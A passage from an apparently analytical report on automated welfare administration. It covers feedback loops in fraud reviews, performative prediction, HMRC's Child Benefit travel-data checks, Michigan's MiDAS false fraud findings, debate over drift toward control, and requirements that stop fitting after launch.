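Selective labels do more damage when an agency uses where it found errors before to decide where to look next. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have errors in 10% of claims. The agency has found 60 errors in North and 40 in South in past reviews, perhaps because North once had more staff. It now carries out 100 reviews in each round.

Suppose the agency has found 60 errors in North and 40 in South. If it divides the next 100 reviews in proportion to those totals, North gets 60 reviews and South gets 40. At a 10% error rate in both districts, these reviews find about 6 more errors in North and 4 in South. The totals are now 66 and 44, which is still a 60:40 split, so the following 100 reviews are divided the same way. If the agency instead sends every review to the district with the higher total, it finds about 10 more errors in North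 and none in South.

| Allocation rule | Total finds after 1 round (North, South) | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past finds | 66, 44 | 120, 80 |
| Everything to the leading district | 70, 40 | 160, 40 |

Under the proportional rule, the gap never closes, and it widens from 20 finds to 40 although North's share stays at 60%. Under the other rule, North's share reaches 80% after ten rounds, and the agency has learned nothing new about South. In either case, a manager cannot tell from the total number of finds that the districts are equally accurate.

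*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of police patrols to analyse the role of chance, which the averages do not show. The model represents crimes already discovered in two areas as red and black balls in an urn. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in each is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls, so it does not settle at half.

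With 60 and 40 balls at the start, North's share would end up between about 50% and 70% in roughly 95% of cases. With only 3 and 2 balls, the range is about 19% to 93%. So a few lucky finds can create a new imbalance when the history is short, but a long history tends to preserve the old one.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues show that with rates of 10% and 11%, the area with 11% eventually gets every patrol. But if South had the 11% rate and started with 40 finds against North's 60, it would take about 650 rounds of 100 reviews, on average, just to catch up. A benefit agency would probably change its rules or software long before that, so the old imbalance may matter more in practice than the long-run result.

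The process can be faster when old records drop out of the data. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1% chance of being removed per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the area with the most crime received all the patrols, although its underlying rate justified only 56.7% of them. Adding crimes reported by residents moved the split closer to the correct one but not all the way. Changes that claimants report on their own initiative might have a similar steadying effect on benefit data, as long as claimants in both districts report them equally well.

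The agency can correct for how often it reviews each district. Ensign and colleagues do this by discarding a share of each area's finds equal to its share of visits. North gets 60% of the reviews, so the agency would drop 60% of its 6 finds and 40% of South's 4, keeping 2.4 from each. Both districts would then add the same amount to the data, and the split would move towards half. An analyst could get the same information by dividing finds by reviews, which gives 10% in both districts.

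Neither calculation works if the agency has stopped reviewing claims in South. Both also assume that reviewers find errors at the true rate. If staff in North search bank statements line by line and staff in South only glance at them, the corrected figures will still make North look worse. The findings come from mathematics and simulation, not records of real patrols. The Dutch Tax Administration's monitoring list, described earlier, created a similar loop, but nobody has measured how far it pushed the selection of families away from their true error rates.

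### When a model changes the people it predicts

In the two districts, the agency's choices change only what it discovers, since the error rate stays at 10%. A model can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely.

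They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. Z is one person's recorded facts and outcome, and the loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that person. Retraining then means choosing the next model to fit the population that the current one has produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the average loss smallest. A *performatively stable* model θ* is one that retraining would leave unchanged:

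θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Suppose a model predicts whether a review will end with the agency stopping a claimant's benefit. Before the agency uses the model, reviews end this way for 70% of claimants without a permanent address and 30% of the others. The agency then demands more evidence from claimants with higher scores, and some who are entitled to the benefit can't produce it. For every 10 points a group's score is above 50%, its actual rate of stopped benefits rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points below, the rate falls by 2 points.

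| Round | Scores of the two groups | Actual rates after using those scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% |
| 2 | 74%, 26% | 74.8%, 25.2% |
| 3 | 74.8%, 25.2% | 74.96%, 25.04% |
| Stable point | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% |

Each retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the population shifts when the model changes by a given amount. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. The population must react weakly enough that each retraining brings the model closer to a point where retraining no longer changes it.

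If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle, a point *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats in its survey of the field. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples can be adapted to benefits. If the model predicts that errors are rare, the agency stops checking and everybody makes errors. The next model predicts errors everywhere, so the agency checks everyone and the errors stop, and the predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1 forever.

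The guarantee also does not cover many models that agencies use. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees, for instance, do not have the smooth, bowl-shaped loss that the proof requires. And Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same population whichever year the agency uses it, and a change in benefit law would violate that assumption.

A stable point can still be a bad one. At 75% and 25%, the scores match reality exactly, so the model would pass any test of accuracy. But 5 of every 100 people in the first group lose their benefit because of the extra demands their scores triggered. Retraining will never remove this effect, because the model already fits the population it helped create.

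Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest loss once its own effects are included. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the optimum's loss is never higher than a stable point's. The two models are close when ε is small, but they differ in this example. With squared error as the loss, the optimum scores the groups at about 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become about 77% and 23%. The average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because outcomes nearer to 0% or 100% are easier to predict. Even more people in the first group lose their benefit. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so an agency that cares about wrongly stopped benefits would have to include them in the loss.

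### How Indonesian households responded

Indonesia provides unusually direct evidence of how strongly claimants react to selection rules. Its government chooses aid recipients partly by asking households what they own. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, tested whether such questions change what households say they own or what they buy. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards to a census of 25 million households.

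Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference then faded. Actual television sales did not change, and neither did reported or actual ownership of SIM cards. The recorded X therefore showed a small, temporary change in possessions that had not happened, and this error would have entered any model trained on the survey.

Eligibility rules may affect people's work more than their shopping. An economist writing for Devpolicy, a development policy blog, studied Indonesia's cash transfers of 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the first year after the later programmes, employment fell by about 2% and formal employment by around 8%. Recipients were less likely to move into formal jobs, but no more likely to leave them. The later rounds ranked households partly by employment status and occupation, so people near the cut-off may have feared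 that a formal job would disqualify them from future help. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from employment figures. The effects were also modest and short-lived. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings.

The television experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect because its provinces were chosen at random. Together, the findings suggest that ε is often small for people's own behaviour, which favours retraining. But these programmes decided who would receive help, and households might react differently to the risk of an investigation. Little is known about how people respond to machine-learning models. They may find it harder to adapt to a rule they can't work out, or they may become more cautious about everything. In the invented example above, the agency's own demands for evidence changed the outcome,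 which can happen even if claimants don't react strategically.

### Linked databases and borrowed definitions

New data can also come from outside the agency. Dutch municipalities, UWV and the SVB exchange information automatically through SUWInet, a network that also connects to other organisations. According to Segeren and colleagues, the network links their processes as well as their data.

Such links save claimants from having to report the same fact repeatedly, but a field's definition usually comes from the organisation that first needed it. Suppose one agency records wages in the month an employer pays them, while another has to assess them by the month in which a person earned them. If Farid's employer pays his March wages late, in April, the first agency's record shows no income for March and double income for April. Combining the two agencies' databases can then produce a false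 suspicion even if neither contains a mistake. The agency that sends the data may also change the definition later without the receiving agency hearing of it.

A new data source can also change whom a system is able to find. Devpolicy reports that Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to direct emergency payments during the pandemic. In the rural programme, this reached 47% of poor people, compared with 33% under targeting by area alone. But the 15% of people living in households without a phone risked exclusion, and better prediction from phone data would not help them. In Bangladesh, phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, while a model based on household surveys identified 52%.

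### Travel records and Child Benefit

The clearest recent case of a borrowed definition comes from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC had no reliable way to find those who had moved abroad without telling it. So it arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against the Home Office's travel data. The case involves data matching and staff decisions rather than a machine-learning model.

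The Home Office flagged anyone who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Its data, collected for border purposes, came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they recorded an intention to travel. Someone who fell ill and missed the flight could still appear to have left. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence by themselves.

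In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claimants ineligible. The full programme, which began in August 2025, differed in three ways. Experienced staff were not available, so HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. It replaced a short form with a 14-page one for people who had travelled to most European countries. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months, which nobody at HMRC had planned. The share of claimants with a match looked much the same as before, so HMRC noticed this change only after the programme had started.

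By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. The benefit is now worth £44.95 a week to a parent with two children. HMRC asked parents under enquiry to prove their residence with items such as bank statements, travel tickets and letters from a school and a doctor, and it ended the benefit if they did not reply. The data caused particular problems in Northern Ireland because they did not cover the land border with Ireland. A mother who flew from Belfast to Spain and came home through Dublin would have a record of leaving but none of returning.

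| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First full programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Removed after payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

These percentages are based on everyone HMRC investigated, including people in the pilot whom the payroll check removed before an enquiry. The pilot figure is therefore 54% here, not 61%. In the full programme, the people in the payroll row had already lost their payments. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives the number of eligible people with suspended payments as "over 8000", which apparently leaves out the 5,327 whom HMRC reinstated after the payroll check. With them, the total is more than 14,000.

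The latest official figures are in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, confirming about 14,400 people as eligible and finding about 9,300 (39%) ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people under enquiry were eligible.

All three kinds of data change may have contributed to the fall from 54% to 38%. The longer period brought different people into the programme, which is a change in P(X). It may also have weakened the connection between a flag and living abroad, since a person could have been away four years ago and returned long ago. Some claimants did not yet have the child in question at the time of the absence. Finally, after complaints in October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which changed what counted as eligible. HMRC attributes the fall mainly to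 this change, and the National Audit Office thinks it probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the people recorded as eligible may not have been.

The results also depend on when they are read. Among closed cases, the share found ineligible was 8% in November 2025, 41% in February 2026 and 39% in July, although the 23,800 people under enquiry were the same throughout. HMRC could quickly confirm people who had good evidence, while findings of ineligibility usually took longer. A model trained on the closed cases in November would have learned that a travel flag meant very little, and one trained in February would have learned that it meant a lot. The figures in Marks's letter also do not separate people who had moved abroad from people who never answered, and a model trained on the label "ineligible" would treat both groups the same.

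HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and resumed in March 2026. It restored the early payroll check, added data on ferry and rail journeys, excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic, and stopped suspending payments at the outset. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. That share is higher than the earlier 39%, but comparing the two is premature because the earlier figures changed so much as cases closed.

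The first full programme saved an estimated £60 million, compared with the £128 million HMRC had initially assumed for the year. Marks expects the longer-term savings to fall short of the original estimate too. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period, this time with safeguards for absences that predate a claim. DWP is also reviewing whether it could use the travel data. Its benefits have their own rules on time abroad, so the same 12-week flag could mean something different for each benefit.

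## Whether systems drift toward control, and what reversal costs

Most of the changes described so far moved systems towards checking and sanctioning people, but some went the other way. HMRC, for instance, stopped suspending Child Benefit at the start of an enquiry about five months after parents began to complain. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Maxim Dedyaev of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow argues that routine politics pushes welfare systems towards control, and that only courts, legislatures or public scandals push them back.

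### The ratchet argument

The argument that systems drift toward control rests on the fact that agencies can measure enforcement more easily than prevention. An agency can report the total overpayments it stopped and violations it found before the next budget. Prevented harm is much harder to report, because an eviction that never took place leaves no record. When money is short, a manager can defend a fraud team with figures but may have only estimates to defend a support team.

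Software and law then make a strict system hard to loosen. A caseworker can soften a written rule for one person, but once developers have built the rule into software, someone has to change the software to soften it. If a legislature has written the system into law, undoing it takes another law. Dedyaev calls the result an "institutional ratchet", after the tool that turns in only one direction. The argument is strong largely because it doesn't require hostile politicians or a biased model.

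To test it, Dedyaev used documents to trace six American state and county systems over time. He coded six features of each:

- whether its declared function matched what it did
- how well appeals worked
- how tightly the law tied people's entitlements to the system
- where human judgement came in
- which results the agency advertised
- who bore the cost of false positives

He coded these features at fourteen points in time across the six systems, although his list of cases has only thirteen. This produced 84 cells, based on 52 documents. He did all the coding himself, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. But he set out his coding rules and said in advance what evidence would count against each of his four propositions.

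| Proposition | Result that Dedyaev reports |
|---|---|
| Support and control exist within the same system, and institutional design sets the balance | Both were present from the start in all six systems |
| Systems drift towards control more often than towards support | Michigan, New York and Illinois moved towards control, and no system moved back through routine management |
| They do so because the results of control are easier to count | Clear in New York and Michigan, mixed in Illinois; other systems also measured support |
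| Moving back takes outside force and costs far more than the original shift | Michigan took nine years and paid $20 million |

### How MiDAS produced fraud findings

Michigan's is the only one of the six systems where outsiders forced a control-oriented system to change, so the estimate of what reversal costs depends on that case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handles unemployment insurance claims. It ran largely on fixed rules, and the damage it caused did not depend on machine learning. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals ruling, reports that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the software with contractors in 2011 and wanted it to make the decisions in as many parts of the claims process as possible.

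Many suspicions came from a formula called "income-spreading". According to a court record on the legal database vLex, MiDAS averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Suppose a claimant earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. The formula assigns her $500 for every week of the quarter, so she appears to have hidden wages while claiming.

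MiDAS then sent a questionnaire and applied a "logic tree", a fixed sequence of rules, to the answers. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, and so did failure to reply. People who sued the agency alleged that it posted questionnaires only to claimants' online accounts, which many no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. Fraud requires intent, but the agency could infer Denise's intent from her silence. Staff sometimes handled part of the process, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that even then the logic trees required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply.

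If the agency found fraud in an overpayment of $500 or more, it could demand repayment plus damages of four times the overpayment, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017). If Denise had been overpaid $1,000 through an honest mistake, she would owe $1,000, but with a fraud finding she could owe $5,000 before interest.

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that in December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks after that, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money.

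### How many findings were wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for the 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share it later reversed |
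|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped. But involving a person does not make the process safe when 44% of its fraud findings are still wrong.

Most reversals concerned people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In other cases, the agency discovered that claimants had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits for. MiDAS was therefore better at finding irregular payments than an 85% error rate suggests, but it treated those payments as fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a higher error rate, 92%, from a state audit of appeals. People with a good case were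 probably more likely to appeal, so that rate may not apply to people who did not.

Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019), which fits the usual estimate that about 40,000 people were falsely accused.

Michigan also provides some evidence that control has political benefits. MIRS News Service, which covers the state's politics, reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Legislative analysts calculated these figures in about 2015, when MiDAS had been producing fraud findings for only two years, so the system cannot account for all the growth. Still, an agency has less reason to check whether its penalties are correct when the money goes into its own fund.

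### What took nine years

The chronology doesn't support Dedyaev's claim that one administrative decision started the automated accusations and that stopping them took nine years of outside intervention.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | Earliest of the automated fraud findings that the agency later reviewed |
| Spring 2015 | A trade union and others sue in federal court |
| August 2015 | The agency stops automated findings and requires trained staff to review every potential fraud case |
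| February 2017 | The federal case ends in a settlement |
| December 2017 | The governor signs eight reform laws |
| April 2019 | The Michigan Supreme Court limits who can join Bauserman's case |
| July 2022 | The same court rules that the plaintiffs can seek damages |
| January 2024 | A judge gives final approval to a $20 million settlement |

The agency stopped the automated findings less than two years after they began. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) confirms the August 2015 date and describes the federal settlement as codifying practices already in place. Outside pressure probably contributed. The federal suit had begun a few months earlier, and the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April, according to FOX 17 (2016). Dedyaev can still say that the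 agency needed prompting to stop, but the automated findings did not continue for nine years.

The harm continued after the agency stopped using the software. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to suspend collections from thousands of people the agency had accused. The news outlet Bridge Michigan followed Jason Doss, a Ford worker who continued to lose a quarter of his pay after the order. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told the Detroit newspaper Metro Times that staff were applying many of the same abusive standards by hand. Blanchard had an interest in the case, but the 44% reversal rate makes his claim believable. If he was right, staff were still pursuing much of the software's objective.

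Changing the law was quick. MichiganVotes' *2017 House Bill 5167 / Public Act 227* (2017) records that one of the eight bills passed the two chambers by 107 to 0 and 38 to 0, and that the governor signed it less than two months after a committee sent it forward. The package cut the damages for a first fraud offence to the amount obtained, so Denise's maximum bill would fall from $5,000 to $2,000. It also added identity checks, let claimants accused of fraud use the state's advocacy service, and no longer required claimants to be free of fault before the agency could waive repayment. None of the laws compensated people whom the agency had already accused.

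The dispute over compensation took up most of the nine years. The state argued that the claims came too late and that the plaintiffs had other remedies. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claims only from people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of the people the agency had accused early on. In 2022 the court decided by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. For that ruling the court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

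About 3,000 people share the $20 million, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That is roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The judge who approved the settlement called it a recovery of "100 percent" or better for the people the lawyers could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

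Dedyaev therefore compares the effort of starting a programme with the effort of compensating people for it. Compensation for almost any public wrong takes longer than the wrong itself. This difference is serious for claimants, some of whom went bankrupt while they waited, but it is weak evidence that an agency cannot change course.

### Whether Michigan drifted at all

Dedyaev treats MiDAS as the clearest example of a support system turning into a control system, but on the definitions used here, it had a bad specification from the start, and objective change is difficult to find before August 2015. His account goes from the launch in 2013 straight to the automated fraud findings of 2013 to 2015, which leaves hardly any time for drift. The logic trees were part of the design, and he describes MiDAS in his conclusion as a system that Michigan launched to identify people fraudulently receiving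 benefits.

Dedyaev also misdates MiDAS, the Michigan system, in one passage that presents it and the New York system as products of the pandemic. He argues that a crisis accelerates drift without causing it, because two systems built during the same crisis developed differently. The comparison fails because MiDAS was already more than six years old when the pandemic began. The correct date does support part of his conclusion, since Michigan built a harsh system without a pandemic.

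He adds that Michigan never returned to a support-oriented system, even after the lawsuits. The later record is mixed. By October 2022 the agency had issued more than 62,000 waivers of overpayments, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A year later state auditors criticised the agency for too little control, after finding more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022 and penalties that it had set too low, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The audit fits the ratchet argument well, because the auditors could count ineligible payments to the dollar, but the waivers fit it less well.

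### The other five systems

New York's Department of Labor provides better evidence of drift. It introduced AI fraud detection for unemployment insurance as an emergency measure in 2020, then made it permanent through a four-year modernisation plan and extended it to a fund for workers excluded from ordinary unemployment benefits. Appeals became harder to win, and the department could find fraud without proving intent. The department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but when the State Comptroller audited the claim, the department could not document the figure and refused to give the auditors the data they needed. A bill to intervene passed one chamber of the legislature but never got a vote in the other. As Dedyaev's argument predicts, the department could advertise control with a number that nobody had verified.

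If people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for those with low incomes, do not choose a managed care plan, Illinois uses an algorithm to assign them one. They then have ninety days to switch. The state wrote this arrangement into law and extended it to about 80% of its Medicaid recipients. The system limits people's choices, but it doesn't accuse or fine anyone, and Illinois did not promote it mainly by citing savings or violations. Dedyaev therefore restricts his claim about countable results to systems that impose sanctions.

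Since 2021, Los Angeles County has used records from several agencies to predict who may become homeless, so that staff can offer help. If the prediction is wrong, the county pays for help that the person may not have needed. Dedyaev expected this system to be at risk of drift, because California had spent $24 billion on homelessness over five years while homelessness kept rising. None of his six features moved towards control in four years. Early assessments suggested a substantial reduction in homelessness, but the key experimental results were still unpublished when he wrote, and he marked the related codes as preliminary. The finding of no drift does not depend on those results, since a programme can remain supportive even if it fails to help.

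Washington uses risk scores to support young people leaving foster care. The system's designers recorded in advance which kind of error they were willing to accept. The state legislature strengthened the programme's supportive purpose through ordinary legislation in 2018 and again in 2022, the second time with more money.

Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which child welfare reports to investigate. Outside evaluators, academics, journalists and federal officials have all examined it. Dedyaev reports that staff do override the score, which suggests that their judgement is more than a formality, but families still have no way to appeal. He finds that nine years of scrutiny did not change any of the six features he codes. Those features do not include the target variable. The county has used several versions of the tool, and if a new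 version predicted a different outcome, his coding would not show the change.

### Problems with the one-way claim

Three of the six systems moved, all of them towards control. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, all three would still have moved towards control one time in eight. If Michigan was harsh from the start, only two systems moved, and the chance rises to one in four. The evidence is weaker than these odds suggest, because Dedyaev chose each case for the part it could play in his argument. He selected New York, for example, to show routine drift. Cases chosen this way can show how drift works but not how common it is.

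He acknowledges that relying on documents creates a further bias. A system that ends up in court leaves complaints, rulings and audits, while a manager who quietly stops pursuing small overpayments may leave no record except an internal email. Quiet drift towards control can also go unrecorded, so it is hard to say how better evidence would change the total.

Dedyaev may not count drift consistently. He writes in one passage that Allegheny County began to advertise more supportive results in the tool's second phase, and in another that none of the six features changed, although advertised results are one of them. The shift may have been too small to alter that feature's code. But in New York he counts a worsening of appeals as drift even though the code stayed the same. By that standard, Allegheny moved slightly towards support, apparently without a court, a law or a scandal forcing it to.

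Dedyaev calls the distribution of false-positive costs the decisive feature, but he also uses it to judge whether a system leans towards support or control. A system that makes claimants bear the cost of its errors therefore counts as control-oriented almost by definition. The distribution also barely changes within any case, so it may explain why Los Angeles and Michigan began so differently, but it cannot by itself explain why Illinois moved when it did. Dedyaev argues that the cost of error determines whether political pressure moves a system. This is plausible, but testing it would require systems in which the cost shifts from one side to the other.

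Washington is a problem for the claim that routine politics pushes systems only towards control. Dedyaev classes the two acts as outside interventions. He also points out, fairly, that strengthening support is easier than reversing control, and Washington's programme had never become punitive. But passing a bill and funding a programme are routine political acts. If ordinary legislation counts as an outside intervention whenever it favours support, the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

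Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Dutch politicians moved from fraud control to care and then towards efficiency, Rotterdam suspended its risk model within months of a critical audit, and the American tax authority cut its audits of low-income workers after researchers published a racial disparity. Outsiders had applied pressure in each case, but each change took far less than nine years. Dedyaev limits his conclusions to American states and counties, so these cases do not directly refute him, but they suggest that the drift he describes is a tendency, strongest where an agency can impose sanctions and reports its success in money saved.

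### Conditions that may block drift

Dedyaev identifies five conditions that may keep a system from sliding towards control.

| Condition | Main example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state bears the cost of errors | Los Angeles | Overlaps with his definition of support |
| People exercise judgement before there is a decision, with the score as an aid | Los Angeles, Allegheny | Allegheny stayed stable but control-oriented |
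| No law ties entitlements to the model | Los Angeles | In Washington, a law protected support |
| Outsiders evaluate the system continuously | Los Angeles | Allegheny's evaluations preserved its faults as well |
| A statute sets a supportive goal | Washington | Only one example |

Los Angeles had all of the first four conditions, so its experience cannot show which mattered. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Another possible explanation for the outcome in Los Angeles is that the system had no power to stop anyone's benefits, and officials would have had to give it that power before using it for enforcement.

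The examples also do not transfer easily to benefit reviews, where an agency has to recover some overpayments and cannot respond to every error with extra help. But the agency can bear more of the cost while the facts are uncertain. Michigan agreed in 2017 to keep delaying collection while a claimant appeals a fraud finding, and HMRC now continues Child Benefit during the early part of an enquiry. Either agency may never recover some of the money, but claimants who turn out to be entitled to it do not have to go without it in the meantime.

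## Why a specification fixed at launch stops fitting

Michigan's unemployment software had a bad specification from its first day. A specification can also be correct at launch and become wrong later, even if nobody changes the software. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, 1997) gives software engineers a compact way to describe how this happens.

### The requirements formula

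Zave and Jackson distinguish three kinds of statement. A *requirement*, R, describes how people want the world to be once the system is running. The specification, S, describes what the system must do. *Domain knowledge*, K, consists of relevant facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the system. A specification is adequate if R follows logically from K and S together:

K, S ⊢ R

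The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Jureta (2015) quotes the full conditions in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. The customer must have accepted R as a complete statement of what they want, and someone must have checked that K is true. K and S must also be consistent, because a contradiction proves any requirement.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) explain the formula with a traffic light in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, their slides for a university course. The light never shows green to two crossing roads at once (S), and the city wants no collisions between cars from the two roads (R). S alone does not prove R, because a driver can ignore a red light. The proof also needs K, the assumption that drivers obey the signals and their cars work. If drivers stopped obeying the signals, cars would crash even though the light still met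 its specification.

An invented benefit rule works the same way. A monthly benefit is meant for people who earned less than €1,000 that month.

- **R:** The agency pays everyone who earned less than €1,000 and nobody who earned more.
- **S:** The software withholds the payment if payroll records show €1,000 or more, and otherwise pays.
- **K:** Payroll records show everything that a person earned that month.

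Under K, the records match earnings, and under S, payment depends on the records. Payment therefore depends on earnings, as R requires. To test the software, developers enter a record of €999 and check that it pays, then enter €1,000 and check that it doesn't.

Now suppose delivery companies start treating their couriers as self-employed, so the couriers' income no longer appears in payroll records. Luca earns €1,400, but none of it appears in his record, so the software pays him. Or suppose K stays true, but parliament adds a requirement that an official consider hardship before withholding a payment. Sofia earned €1,050 and spent most of it on an emergency, but the software withholds her benefit without anyone considering her hardship.

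| | At launch | Couriers leave payroll | Parliament adds hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | True | False | True |
| R | Depends on earnings | Depends on earnings | Depends on earnings and hardship |
| Software tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the system meet R? | Yes | No | No |

The tests keep passing because they start with a payroll record and compare the result with S. They never check whether the record matches Luca's earnings or whether S still matches the law.

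Many of the changes in earlier sections are changes in K or R. When HMRC's travel data grew from one year to five, a recorded departure became weaker evidence that someone lived abroad, so K changed. In the childcare benefits scandal, a court changed R in 2019 without a new statute. Caseworkers can also deviate from S. Godfrey and his co-authors advise designers to specify the behaviour of any people in a system and to accept that those people will not follow the specification.

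Machine learning makes the proof harder to check. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to automated car braking. A trained model learns from examples, so nobody writes S out in full, and much of K is implicit in the assumption that the road will resemble the training data. When their simulated car failed to brake for a child in bad weather, they could repair the proof by improving S, restating R, or narrowing K to exclude conditions the car can't handle.

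A welfare agency has the same options, with different consequences for claimants. HMRC narrowed the conditions for its checks by excluding people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic, which spared them a pointless enquiry. But an agency could also repair the proof in Sofia's case by persuading parliament to drop the hardship test. Both changes count as successes under the formula, because it takes R as given.

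The formula also suggests that the work has an end. Zave counts it as a merit of the framework that it defines exactly when requirements engineering is complete. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), what remains after that is largely a technical matter of building S. For a benefit system, the proof holds only until K or R changes. Jureta raises a different problem. A proof either succeeds or fails, while many aims are matters of degree. To judge an aim such as "as few unnecessary reviews as possible", an agency has to compare several specifications and decide how much each aim is worth.

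### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework is a real case in which R changed and S did not. Australia has used it since July 2018 to penalise people on unemployment payments who miss "mutual obligations" such as job searches and appointments. It combines rule-based software with human decisions and does not learn from data. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, applies the financial penalties.

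People get demerits for missing obligations, and those with enough demerits enter a "Penalty Zone". While there, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. A third failure cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

The original law used the word "must": the government had to impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022, "must" was changed to "may", so officers had to decide whether the person had an excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's example was someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

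The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how officers still considered only whether a person had an excuse. The software cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded a failure without one, which had been correct under the old law but was unlawful under the new one.

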